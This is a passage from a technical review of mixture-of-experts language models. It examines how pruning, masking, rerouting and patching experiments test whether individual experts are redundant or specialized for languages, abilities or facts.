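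These results contradict the idea that selection criteria are interchangeable, at least when pruning is severe. Li and Xu's results show more starkly that removing some experts does far more damage than removing others. In a preliminary test, removing just 48 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts, in equal numbers from each layer, raised perplexity from 11.82 to 496.85. Yet on another test, removing 256 experts chosen by their criterion raised perplexity only from 15.41 to 16.19.

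Still, the reply partly supports Engmann and colleagues' larger point. Li and Xu's score is a small simulated intervention, not a routing statistic. It calculates how subtracting an expert's output would change the vector that the next part of the model receives. It beats frequency because it comes closer to measuring the effect of removal, but it is an approximation because it holds the router's choices fixed. *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning* (2026) points out that the exact damage from deleting an expert also depends on the new weights of the surviving experts and the output of the replacement.

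Frequency has a mixed record. When Li and Xu removed half of OLMoE's experts, it came close to the best of ten published methods, which reached a perplexity of 48.03. In the larger models that Tseng and colleagues pruned, it ranked last of five criteria in 43 of 54 conditions. REAP's results vary just as much. Using it to remove only a quarter of OLMoE's experts raised perplexity to 871, but Lasby and colleagues report that using it to remove half the experts from two very large models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2, caused almost no loss in code generation.

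To show that frequency carries any information about importance, a researcher would have to compare deleting experts by frequency with deleting them at random. Neither Li and Xu nor Tseng and colleagues include random deletion in their main comparisons. The test would need several random draws, because *Generic Expert Coverage for Pruning Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) found that random baselines from a single draw can mislead, perhaps because the result depends on whether the draw includes a super expert. The same paper warns that pruning by a single importance score tends to keep experts that dominate the average text and delete those that support less common behaviour. A specialist in a rare language could therefore rank among the least important experts in the model.

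A drop in benchmark scores after pruning also doesn't show that the pruned experts held the missing knowledge. *Finding Fantastic Experts in MoEs* (2025) reports that pruning experts mainly damages a model's ability to follow instructions, and that a few worked examples in the prompt or some further training can restore much of the lost performance.

### Redundancy within and beyond a layer

Engmann and colleagues base their claim about redundancy on removing up to seven of a layer's eight selected experts in OLMoE, starting with the highest-weighted. The table gives the average rise in loss, in nats, over 500 token positions.

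| Experts removed | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

The table does not show later removals raising the loss more than earlier ones, as they should if the eight experts were compensating for one another, since fewer substitutes would remain each time. In layer 9, removing the first two experts raised the loss by 0.060 nats, and removing five more added only 0.023. The order of removal explains some of this, because the later experts had lower weights. But once seven are gone, only one is left to compensate for them, so much of the tolerance must come from outside the group. Either other layers supply what is missing, or predictions seldom depend on what these experts add. Removing the eighth expert too would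 show how much it contributes.

Averages can also make a layer look redundant by hiding the tokens on which a specialist would matter. With seven experts removed, the median rise in loss was below 0.02 nats at every layer tested, including the last. At the 95th percentile, the rise was 2.63 nats in layer 15, so the probability of the correct token fell at least 14-fold at one position in twenty. In the other layers, the 95th percentile was as high as 0.71 nats, enough to halve that probability. The experiment doesn't show what the strongly affected positions have in common.

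Developers used similar tests before anyone applied them to pruning statistics. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), which introduced a design with many small experts, disabled different proportions of the experts that the router ranked highest. Loss rose faster in DeepSeekMoE than in an enlarged version of GShard, an older design, although the two had the same loss when intact. The developers took this as a sign that DeepSeekMoE's experts were less redundant. That reading is reasonable, but an expert can, like the super experts, be hard to replace without specializing in a subject.

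Sparse models may be less fragile than dense ones. In *Deconstructing Pre-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared OLMoE with the dense model OLMo-7B on 906 facts and associations, such as which country a capital belongs to. They scored each neuron by how much adding its output raised the log-probability of the right answer, then masked the top-scoring components. The table shows how much less often the right answer then appeared among the model's top ten predictions.

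| Components masked | OLMoE | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Top attention head | 0.06% | 16.46% |
| Top 10 attention heads | 9.44% | 50.43% |
| Top 1% of feed-forward neurons | 35.47% | 96.19% |

Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that knowledge is more distributed in sparse models. The result for neurons is hard to interpret, because OLMoE runs only an eighth of its experts on each token, so many of the masked neurons may have been idle on a given question. OLMoE was also trained on about twice as much text, with more code and mathematics. The result for attention heads is more striking, because ten heads are about 4 per cent of OLMoE's total but only 1 per cent of OLMo's. However, attention heads run on every token in both models, and the experiment didn't remove any whole experts.

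### Does "no effect" mean "no role"?

When removing an expert changes nothing, it is tempting to conclude that the expert had no role. The argument is:

1. If an expert has a role in producing an output, removing it changes that output.
2. Removing this expert doesn't change the output.
3. Therefore this expert has no role in producing it.

The logic is valid, but the first premise is false. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains why with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have shattered it. The bottle still breaks if only one of them throws, so by the test of removal neither rock broke it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have hit only if hers had missed, they call it preemption. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, even though the bottle would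 have broken without it.

Overdetermination and preemption could both occur among experts. Suppose experts A and B each raise the score of a closing bracket enough, on their own, to make the model certain to produce one. This is overdetermination, and removing A doesn't change the prediction because B still contributes. In preemption, B would contribute nothing until A was removed. The table shows how the loss might rise, in arbitrary units, under these and two simpler arrangements.

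| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | B's contribution after A is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither matters | 0 | 0 | 0 | Unchanged |
| Effects add up | 1 | 1 | 2 | Unchanged |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 2 | Unchanged |
| B replaces A | 0 | 0 | 2 | Rises |

Removing A and B together distinguishes the first arrangement from the last two, which removing them separately can't do. The joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects in the first arrangement and exceeds it in the last two, where one expert can compensate for the loss of the other. Recording B's output before and after A's removal then shows whether B was already contributing or started only after A was removed.

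Mueller gives self-repair as an example of preemption in real models. Self-repair includes the later attention layer that McGrath and colleagues saw compensate for an earlier one, and "backup" heads that take over when another head is removed. Repair is often partial, so removing the first component usually has some effect. Sparse models can also repair themselves through routing, because a changed residual stream can lead later routers to select different experts. Masking an expert with rerouting substitutes another expert by design.

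Simultaneous overdetermination is less well established. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated it in a large language model, and that when several components push the output in the same direction, their effects usually add up. Each component would then have a small effect that a large enough experiment could detect. A null result from a few hundred tokens may therefore mean that the sample was too small, rather than that another component was substituting for the one tested.

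Redundancy also doesn't show that an expert is functionally specialized. If expert B can fully replace expert A, A may well have a role in closing brackets, but the model doesn't depend on A in particular. A and B might be specialized as a pair even though neither is specialized individually.

Testing sets of experts quickly becomes impractical. OLMoE has more than 500,000 pairs of experts, and a single layer has over four billion possible groups of eight. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which adds one component at a time according to its effect. But when any one of several experts is enough to produce a behaviour, each has no effect at first, so the search has no basis for choosing among them. He also recommends activating components where they are normally inactive, which may identify an expert that is sufficient for a behaviour even if it isn't necessary.

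Tseng and colleagues took a cheaper approach to pairs in their pruning method, HOPE. They score a set of experts *P* by

$$\sum_{i \in P}\sum_{j \in P} F_{ij}$$

where *F_ij* is the average product of the two experts' weighted output lengths on tokens where both run. Squaring the combined contribution is what makes pairs matter. If two experts each contribute an output of length 1 on separate tokens, the squares sum to 2. If both contribute on the same token, the square of the total is 4. At pruning rates of 40 to 50 per cent, HOPE had an average rank of 1.58 among five methods. Its advantage over REAP, which scores experts one at a time, was greatest when many experts were removed.

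This supports the view that the damage from losing an expert depends on which others are lost with it. However, the score doesn't detect overdetermination. It uses only the lengths of the outputs, so it doesn't distinguish two experts that cancel each other out from two that reinforce each other. It also covers only experts in the same layer and doesn't account for what later layers do with their combined output.

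A large joint effect also needs a control, because removing many experts can damage a model in general. The natural control is to remove equally large sets of experts from the same layers, matched for how often they run and how much they output.

In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) tested whether removing a single expert affects predictions about a particular subject. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they identified the experts that the router most often ranked first for religious words. They removed one of these at one layer, on prompts where the router had selected it, and compared the effect with that of removing another expert of similar output size. Over 42 prompts, removing the target expert lowered the probability of religious words by 0.09 percentage points more than removing the other expert, with a confidence interval from 0.43 points more to 0.24 points less. Athmaram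 and colleagues suggest that the model may compensate for one missing expert, but the result is equally compatible with an expert that contributed nothing particular to religion. Removing a single expert cannot distinguish these explanations, and they leave the joint removal of such experts across layers to future work.

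## Does removing experts damage one ability and spare the others?

Removing many experts together can damage a model in general, so someone who masks a set of "Arabic experts" has to show that the model gets worse at Arabic and stays good at other things. Selectivity is the degree to which an intervention affects its target function and spares others. Measuring it requires at least two tests for each intervention, one on the target function and one on another function.

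### Dissociations

Neuropsychologists have long inferred how the brain is organized from which abilities an injury damages and which it spares. If a patient loses one ability and keeps another, the case is a single dissociation. If another patient shows the opposite pattern, the two cases form a double dissociation. In the textbook example, people with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly but understand much of what they hear, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but understand poorly.

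A single dissociation, in which a patient loses one ability but keeps another, is weak evidence for separate mechanisms because the lost ability may just be harder. Suppose a grammar test needs 8 units of some general resource, a vocabulary test needs 5, and an injury cuts a patient's supply from 10 units to 6. The patient fails grammar and passes vocabulary, though both tests draw on the same resource. A double dissociation, in which another patient shows the reverse pattern, rules out this explanation because no level of the resource would let a patient pass grammar and fail vocabulary.

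Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that each ability has its own mechanism. Injuries to different parts of one shared system can each hurt a different ability most, and researchers who search through many patients for opposite patterns will find some by chance. A patient's performance also depends on the rest of the brain, which may compensate for the injury in ways that a healthy brain doesn't use.

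Artificial networks remove some of these difficulties, because the experimenter chooses the damage and can test the same network before and after. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) describes how early network models of the mind reproduced naming errors and grammatical impairments when researchers damaged selected parts. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), which studies small recurrent networks, defines modularity as double dissociation, meaning that zeroing one part of the network's state must impair task A and spare task B, and zeroing another part must do the reverse. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) guards against circularity by using one task to choose neurons and measuring the damage on other tasks, both in the same domain and in different ones.

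The choice of which experts to remove can also predetermine the result. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) removed experts one at a time to simulate aphasia, and found 551 whose loss lowered scores on tests of meaning and 1,020 whose loss lowered scores on a test of syntax. The most damaging experts for the two abilities overlapped, so the study left the shared ones out of the larger lesions meant to imitate Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. This is reasonable for a simulation, but it would be circular as a test of whether meaning and syntax depend on different experts, because the excluded experts are the best evidence that they don't.

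### Six families in Command A+

Salomone and colleagues ran the most direct test of selectivity in a large sparse model, using Command A+. They recorded how much routing weight each expert received on labelled text and defined six families, each made of the 16 experts with the highest lift for Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code or general reasoning. They pre-registered the families and their supposed roles, fixing both before removing any experts. Then they masked each family with rerouting and measured the rise in loss on several kinds of text.

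A family counts as modular if it passes two tests. Its effect on its own target must exceed the effect of random removal, which Salomone and colleagues estimated from about ten random sets of 16 experts and set at the mean plus two standard deviations. Its largest effect on anything else must also be no more than a third of its effect on the target:

$$\max_{B \neq A} \Delta_B(F) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{3}\,\Delta_A(F)$$

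Here Δ_A(*F*) is the rise in loss on target *A* when family *F* is masked. The table gives the results in nats, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for the effect on the target. The language results come from Wikipedia articles not used to choose the families.

| Family | Effect on target | Random limit | Largest other effect | One third of effect on target | Point rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
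| Arabic | 1.80 (1.73–1.86) | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.60 | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 (1.23–1.36) | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.43 | Pass |
| Chinese | 0.63 (0.59–0.67) | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.21 | Fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 (0.33–0.41) | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 0.12 | Pass |
| Code | 0.49 (0.39–0.61) | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 0.16 | Fail |
| General | 0.10 (0.05–0.16) | 0.19 | – | – | Fail |

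Arabic passes by a wide margin. Spanish passes by 0.002 nats and code fails by 0.009, but both margins disappear when the figures are rounded. Removing the general family of experts does no more damage to its target than removing random experts does.

Salomone and colleagues also applied a stricter rule that accounts for sampling error, and only the Arabic family passes it. The upper end of the confidence interval for the largest other effect must be less than a third of the lower end of the interval for the target effect. This limit is 0.58 (1.73/3) for Arabic, 0.41 (1.23/3) for Spanish and 0.11 for mathematics. The Spanish family fails because the estimated damage to Arabic is itself above the limit. The mathematics family fails because the confidence interval for damage to general reasoning extends above the limit, although the estimate is only 0.08.

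The paper's headline claim, that only one family in six is a robust module, depends on this stricter rule. The pre-registered rule was looser and accepts three. Failing the stricter rule also doesn't show that a family is entangled with other functions. By the point estimates, mathematics is slightly more selective than Arabic, since its largest off-target effect is 22 per cent of its effect on the target, compared with 24 per cent for Arabic. Mathematics fails the stricter rule because its effects are small relative to their uncertainty, so a larger sample might change the result.

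A family can also fail the one-third rule and still be part of a double dissociation. Masking the Arabic family raised loss by 1.80 on Arabic and by at most 0.43 on Spanish. Masking the Spanish family raised it by 1.29 on Spanish and 0.43 on Arabic. A neuropsychologist would call this a double dissociation between the two languages, even though the Spanish family barely passes one rule and fails the other.

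The main experiment used a version of the model with expert weights compressed to 4 bits, which might have blurred differences between experts, so Salomone and colleagues repeated it at full precision. In the repeat, masking the Arabic family raised Arabic loss by 1.81 nats, against a random limit of 0.69, and Arabic was again the only family to pass the stricter rule. Spanish went from passing the looser rule by 0.002 to failing it by 0.015.

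### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

Salomone and colleagues scored the same families of experts in several ways, and most of their conclusions changed with the scoring method. On FLoRes-200, a set of passages translated into many languages, removing the Spanish family seemed to damage only Spanish. The damage to Arabic appeared only when they switched to Wikipedia.

For mathematics and code, the table uses the loss on correct solutions, and by that measure the mathematics family passes the looser rule. It fails when the model has to solve problems itself. Masking the family then lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on MATH-500 and by 11 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, and the second drop is far more than a third of the first. Salomone and colleagues suggest that solving problems exercises reasoning that both tests share, whereas scoring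 a short correct answer doesn't. That is plausible, but they used only 25 problems from MATH-500 and 80 from MMLU-Pro, so the drops amount to four problems and about nine.

Masking the code family of experts left accuracy unchanged on 60 programming tasks from HumanEval, but it raised loss on the text of coding problems by 1.29 nats, more than for any other ability. It also raised loss on mathematics problems by 0.62 nats. The model evidently uses these experts to predict the wording of coding problems. It is unclear whether it also needs them to write working programs, because 60 tasks are too few to rule out a modest effect. The model's accuracy on Belebele, a multilingual reading test, was so close to the maximum that Salomone and colleagues could not use it to detect damage from masking the language families.

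They conclude from the pattern that languages generally separate more cleanly than abilities, because a script and vocabulary are surface features that a router can sort by, while mathematics and code share computations. Only one of the three languages passes, which is weak support for this conclusion, especially as Chinese also has a distinctive script and clearly fails.

Salomone and colleagues also masked up to 32 of the experts the model used most widely across all kinds of text. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell gradually, by about 11 points at most, the same drop as when they masked the 16 mathematics experts. They conclude that this widely used core is redundant. But these experts weren't used much more than others, since the busiest 64 of the 128 received only about 62 per cent of the routing weight, compared with 50 per cent under even routing. The model's always-active shared expert also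 kept running.

### Experts that share only a number

Command A+ has 128 experts in each layer, and the paper identifies them only by number. For example, it reports that the Arabic and Spanish families share experts 30 and 86. It describes masking a family "at every MoE layer" and doesn't mention choosing different experts for different layers. A family therefore appears to be the same 16 expert numbers masked in every layer, or about 512 separate networks across the 32 layers.

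Experts are numbered arbitrarily within each layer, so expert 30 in layer 5 has no more connection with expert 30 in layer 20 than with any other expert there. Swapping experts 30 and 86 in one layer, along with the matching rows of the router, would not change what the model computes.

For example, suppose each of 32 layers had eight true Arabic specialists, at unrelated positions. On average, each number would belong to a specialist in two layers. Even the best 16 numbers would belong to specialists in only four or five layers each. A family made from those 16 would contain about 28 per cent of the specialists, and six in seven of its networks would not be Arabic specialists. The missing specialists would make the damage to Arabic smaller, and the unrelated networks would make the damage to other languages larger, so both errors would make the family more likely to fail the one-third rule.

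The Arabic result still holds despite this problem, because removing random sets with the same structure did much less damage. The negative results are much weaker evidence, because they show only that families defined by expert number are seldom selective. Families chosen layer by layer might still be selective. The same weakness affects *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), which averages each expert number's language score over all layers and uses that average to class 18 of the 128 experts in a Nemotron model as specific to Hebrew.

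### What the controls leave open

The random sets match each family in number of experts, but not in how often the model selects them on the target text. High lift means that the model selects the Arabic family unusually often on Arabic text, so masking it displaces more selections than masking a random set. A random set of 16 experts receives 12.5 per cent of selections on average. Masking the Arabic family did 2.8 times as much damage as the random limit. If the family received 35 per cent of the selections on Arabic text, and damage grew in proportion to the selections displaced, masking it could do that much damage even if its experts contributed nothing special.

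Uneven use can make the damage look selective in the same way. Suppose those experts received 35 per cent of selections on Arabic and 8 per cent on English. If each lost selection did the same damage, the English effect would be 23 per cent of the Arabic one, which is under a third. The paper doesn't report the families' shares, but Salomone and colleagues released the routing data, so others could check. A better comparison would remove other experts that handle just as much Arabic without favouring it.

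In another respect the one-third rule is too strict, because it counts all damage to other text against a family, including damage that any removal would cause. Removing the Spanish family raised Arabic loss by 0.43 nats, which is below the limit of 0.64 for random sets and so within the range that removing 16 random experts might cause. The increase is weak evidence that Spanish and Arabic share anything in particular, and Salomone and colleagues leave open whether the two shared expert numbers explain it.

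The rule is also incomplete because it compares language families only with other languages and ability families only with other abilities. An Arabic family could still pass even if removing it also ruined the model's mathematics.

Salomone and colleagues checked their method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which earlier work had found largely separate experts for languages and for tasks. The most-used experts for two languages had a Jaccard overlap of 0.60, compared with 0.19 for a language and a task. In Command A+, the corresponding figures were 0.49 between languages and 0.40 between languages and abilities. These figures measure routing, so they show that the method can find separate routing patterns where they exist, but not that the masking test would recognize a modular family if there were one. Checking the masking test matters more because the study's main conclusion is negative.

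### Two identical experts

In the extreme case of the worry about usage, removing an expert can cause selective damage even though the experts don't differ at all. For example, in a layer that runs one expert per token, experts A and B could have exactly the same weights, while the router sends all Arabic tokens to A and all Spanish tokens to B.

| Intervention | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Zero A | Damaged | Unchanged |
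| Zero B | Unchanged | Damaged |
| Mask A and reroute to B | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Mask B and reroute to A | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Suppose experts A and B compute the same function, but the router sends Arabic tokens to A and other tokens to B. Zeroing each expert in turn gives a perfect double dissociation, even though the experts differ only in the tokens they receive. A routing log would already have shown that difference. Experimenters who zero experts therefore can't infer from selective damage that an expert has a distinctive function. Masking A and rerouting its tokens reveals the error, because B then processes the Arabic tokens as A did.

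With this router, the model's Arabic depends on A, so in that sense A is still the Arabic expert. But functional specialization also requires that other experts don't supply the same ability, and B would supply it if the router selected it.

Rerouting is a less reliable safeguard in models that run several experts per token. Suppose the weights of the selected experts sum to one, and expert *b* replaces expert *a*. The layer's output *y* then changes by

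$$\Delta y = \frac{g_b\,(E_b - y) - g_a\,(E_a - y)}{1 - g_a + g_b}$$

where *g_a* is the weight of the removed expert and *g_b* is the weight the substitute would have on the same scale. Zhou and colleagues give the size of this change as the basis of a pruning method called RAZOR. With one expert per token, *g_a* is 1 and *y* equals *E_a*, so the formula reduces to *E_b* − *E_a*, which is zero for identical experts. With more, the substitute enters at a lower weight. If *g_a* is 0.4, *g_b* is 0.1 and both experts output *E*, the output changes by −0.43(*E* − *y*). Leaving the slot empty and renormalizing would change it by −0.67(*E* − *y*). A perfect copy thus undoes only about a third of the change. In Command A+, which runs eight experts, some selective damage could appear even if every masked expert had an identical twin.

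Trained experts aren't identical, because they have learned from different tokens. Damage is harder to interpret when two experts, A and B, can do the same job but have each adapted to the vectors they usually receive. Rerouting Arabic from A to B would then do some harm, because A has something B lacks. The damage alone can't show whether that is knowledge of Arabic or only a fit to the scale and position of the incoming vectors.

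### Language experts chosen layer by layer

In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) avoided the numbering problem by choosing experts separately in each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They called an expert exclusive to a language if that language made up more than a set share of the expert's total routing frequency across the languages studied. They then masked a language's exclusive experts in early, middle or late layers and rerouted tokens to the remaining experts. They measured answer accuracy and how consistently the model wrote in the right language on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

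| Language | Layers masked | Accuracy | Language consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | Early | −48.0 | +4.8 |
| Swahili | Late | −34.4 | −5.2 |
| Bengali | Early | −31.2 | +1.6 |
| Bengali | Late | −12.4 | −72.8 |
| German | Early | −3.2 | +0.8 |
| German | Late | +1.6 | −73.6 |
| French | Early | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| French | Late | +1.6 | −84.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that early experts support understanding and late experts keep the output in the intended language. The Bengali results fit this best. Masking early experts harmed only accuracy, and masking late experts mainly harmed language consistency, which comes close to a double dissociation. German and French show only a single dissociation, because masking their early experts did little. In Swahili, masking at either depth mostly harmed accuracy.

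Accuracy in German and French stayed intact partly because of how the answers were scored. The answer to a mathematics problem is a number, so a model that switches from French to another language can still get it right. When Chen and colleagues instead asked for text in a specified language, masking late-layer French experts cut consistency from 90.8 to 13.1 per cent.

The damage was also selective between languages. Masking the early Swahili experts cut Swahili accuracy from 54.8 to 6.8 per cent but lowered the average of the other seven languages by only 1.6 points. If none of those seven improved, no single language among them lost more than 11.2 points, which is less than a quarter of the loss in Swahili.

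The main results include no comparison with masking random sets of experts, and the number of experts masked varies with language and depth. Swahili and Bengali have more exclusive experts than German or French, so masking removed more of the model for them. Middle layers have the fewest exclusive experts, and masking those experts changed accuracy by less than a point on average. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that middle layers are not specific to any language, but the change could also be small because so few experts were masked.

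### Experts behind single facts

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, tried to find the experts behind individual facts, which are narrower targets than languages or mathematics. They asked two models the same factual question in up to 42 languages and compared the routing of correct and incorrect answers. Experts with reliably higher routing weights when the answer was correct became candidates. To avoid general-purpose experts, they excluded the first and last few layers and any expert that was among the most heavily weighted on more than 5 per cent of questions. They kept at most 25 experts per question, masked them all at once, with rerouting, and asked the question again.

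As a control, they also masked the experts chosen for a different question. This is a stronger control than masking a random set of the same size, because those experts had passed all the same filters. The table shows the percentage of previously correct answers that became wrong.

| Experts masked | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for this question | 48.0 | 35.5 |
| Chosen for another question | 7.3 | 7.4 |
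| Random set of the same size | 5.0 | 4.4 |

This amounts to a double dissociation averaged over hundreds of facts, since removing the experts for one question impairs answers to that question but hardly affects answers to another. General damage is an unlikely explanation, because each test removed an average of about 20 of 5,760 experts in GLM-4.5-Air and 17 of 6,144 in Qwen3. For 69 of 381 questions, GLM-4.5-Air could no longer answer correctly in any language.

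The control still doesn't match the experts by how often they are used. Experts chosen for a question about stone tools may seldom run on one about a football club, so masking them would change few of the model's expert selections. Bandarkar and colleagues also tested the masking on the same questions and languages that they had used to choose the experts, with no separate set of phrasings. Their method applies only to facts that a model knows in some languages and not in others. Where the model had been right in more than 80 per cent of languages, masking was much less effective, perhaps because the knowledge was more widely distributed. They add that an expert they find may help retrieve a fact without storing it.

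### Large effects without a test of sparing

Some of the most dramatic removal results provide little evidence about selectivity because the researchers tested only the targeted ability. Using the neuron scores described in the previous section, Zhou and colleagues zeroed the tenth of neurons in each layer that scored highest on one kind of text. With the code neurons zeroed, all six models scored at most 0.4 per cent on two programming tests. With either of two sets of mathematics neurons zeroed, they scored about 1 per cent or less on GSM8K. Zeroing a random tenth of the neurons never lowered a test score by more than 15.86 points. Targeted removal did more damage than random removal in 94 of 96 comparisons.

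The neurons matter a great deal for code and mathematics, but Zhou and colleagues tested each damaged model only on the tasks that matched the neurons they had removed. The neurons removed for code included some that also ranked highly for other text, and a model that can no longer write coherent sentences would also score zero on programming. Without a history or translation score for the same damaged model, we can't tell whether it lost only its coding ability or nearly all its abilities.

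Accuracy can also mislead in the other direction. When Zhou and colleagues zeroed medical neurons in Qwen1.5-MoE, its score on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions answered yes, no or maybe, rose from 14.6 to as much as 46.4 per cent. The intact model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions, and the damage shifted it towards the other two answers. Always answering "yes" would have scored 55.2 per cent. They rightly exclude the result, but someone looking only for abilities that survived would have concluded that medical ability did.

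### Keeping the translation experts

Experimenters can also keep the experts that one ability uses and remove the rest. Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026), in *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, did this for translation in gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They ranked experts by the average routing weight each received while the model translated, and removed the lowest-ranked. They kept more experts in layers where routing differed most between languages, mainly the first and last. They measured translation quality with xCOMET, an automatic score from 0 to 1.

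Removing half of gpt-oss-20b's experts, with no further training, lowered its score on the FLoRes-200 translation benchmark from 0.942 to 0.930. The experts to remove were chosen using text in German, Japanese, Bengali and Egyptian Arabic, but translation held up about as well in Russian, Spanish and Mandarin. Removing 69 per cent of the experts lowered the score to 0.859. Training the reduced model on 10,000 translations by the original model (distillation) raised it to 0.904.

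This study included random deletion, unlike the pruning comparisons in the previous section. The table gives average scores on a smaller test with four languages, in both directions, with the same number of experts removed from every layer.

| Experts removed | Lowest routing weight | Random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.883 | 0.883 |
| 25% | 0.883 | 0.715 |
| 50% | 0.845 | 0.377 |
| 75% | 0.494 | 0.008 |

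Routing on a task can therefore be a good guide to which experts can be removed without much harm to performance on that task. The previous section explains why this is compatible with the weak results for single tokens.

The surviving experts, together with the rest of the model, are sufficient for translation, since translation continues without the others. To test whether these experts are also necessary, Martin and colleagues deleted the experts with the highest routing weights instead. Translation collapsed even earlier than under random deletion, so they conclude that many of the retained experts are functionally important.

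Neither result shows that the retained experts are specialized for translation. Martin and colleagues describe their method as favouring "workhorse" experts, which the router uses constantly and which may keep the output stable and well formatted. Such experts could be just as important for arithmetic. Heavily pruned models also tended to fail by looping, producing malformed output or never giving a final answer. Martin and colleagues scored these failures as zero, but the translations the models did complete were often still good, so part of the measured collapse is a loss of general control over the output.

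The researchers tested the pruned models only on translation, and acknowledge that they don't know how the models perform on other tasks. If a model pruned for translation could no longer solve mathematics problems, and one pruned for mathematics could no longer translate, the pair would show a double dissociation. If each model could still do both tasks, the experts removed from it would not have been necessary for either.

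## Can restoring or boosting an expert produce the behaviour?

Restoring or boosting an expert tests whether it is enough to produce a behaviour, while removing it tests whether the behaviour depends on it. For example, masking the Arabic family of experts in Command A+ showed that the model's good Arabic depends on them, but not that adding them to a model with poor Arabic would fix its Arabic.

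In restoration, usually called patching, the experimenter runs the model on an intact prompt and a corrupted one, copies an internal value from the intact run into the corrupted run, and measures how much of the original prediction returns. Boosting, a form of steering, raises an expert's router score during an ordinary run so that the expert runs more often or gets more weight.

Removal and restoration can lead to opposite conclusions about the same expert. Suppose experts A and B together add 2 units to the score of the right answer.

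| Arrangement | Score lost when A is removed | Score gained when only A is restored |
|---|---|---|
| Effects add up | 1 | 1 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 2 |
| Both are needed | 2 | 0 |

Removal overlooks A if either expert is enough, as in the earlier cases of overdetermination. Restoration overlooks A if the answer needs both.

Either kind of experiment also has to establish specificity, the degree to which one expert has an effect that comparable experts lack. Testing specificity means comparing different experts on the same function, whereas testing selectivity means comparing the effects of one intervention on different functions. If restoring any one of a layer's selected experts brought back the right answer equally well, none of them would be specific.

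### Restoring a fact

The patching study by Lu and colleagues, which an earlier section used to check a label, was designed to measure specificity. Its facts come from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each true answer with a false one. For the prompt "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", the true answer is "Virginia" and the false one is "Milan". The measure is the true answer's lead in logits:

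$$\Delta = \ell(\text{true}) - \ell(\text{false})$$

To corrupt the prompt, the researchers added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, here "Virginia State Route 33". They left the other words alone, so the model still had the question but had largely lost what it was about. They then replaced one expert layer's output at the last token with its output from the intact run, and measured the rescue:

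$$\text{Rescue} = \Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{noised}}$$

If noise cuts the lead from 5 logits to −1 and the patch brings it back to 0.5, the rescue is 1.5.

A layer's output combines the outputs of several experts, so the next step was to restore one expert at a time. Expert *e*'s contribution in a given run is the difference between the layer's output with it and without it:

$$c_e(x) = \mathrm{MoE}(x) - \mathrm{MoE}_{\setminus e}(x), \qquad \delta_e = c_e(x_{\text{clean}}) - c_e(x_{\text{noised}})$$

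The researchers added δ_e to the layer's output in the corrupted run. They kept the router's choices fixed, so no other expert was substituted and the other weights stayed the same. If the router selected an expert only in the corrupted run, "restoring" it means subtracting its contribution from the layer's output in that run.

Specificity is the chosen expert's rescue minus the average rescue from a control set *R* of other experts that the router selected in the same layer for the same intact prompt:

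$$\text{Spec} = \text{Rescue}(e^*) - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\text{Rescue}(r)$$

Choosing the best expert and measuring its effect on the same facts would exaggerate that effect. Lu and colleagues therefore collected 256 usable facts for each model, used 128 to choose the layer and expert, and measured the effects on the other 128. An expert had to run on at least 64 of the first 128 facts to be eligible, so that one or two lucky cases couldn't determine which expert was chosen.

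| | Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen layer | 44 | 19 |
| Rescue by the whole layer | 0.901 | 0.457 |
| Chosen expert | 69 | 6 |
| Rescue by the expert | 0.463 | 0.099 |
| Specificity (95% interval) | +0.400 (0.276 to 0.533) | −0.175 (−0.284 to −0.072) |

### One expert in Qwen3

Expert 69 accounts for 51.4 per cent of its layer's mean rescue. The control experts average about 0.06 each, so the other seven selected experts would together account for roughly the rest. The layer seems to have one large contributor and several small ones.

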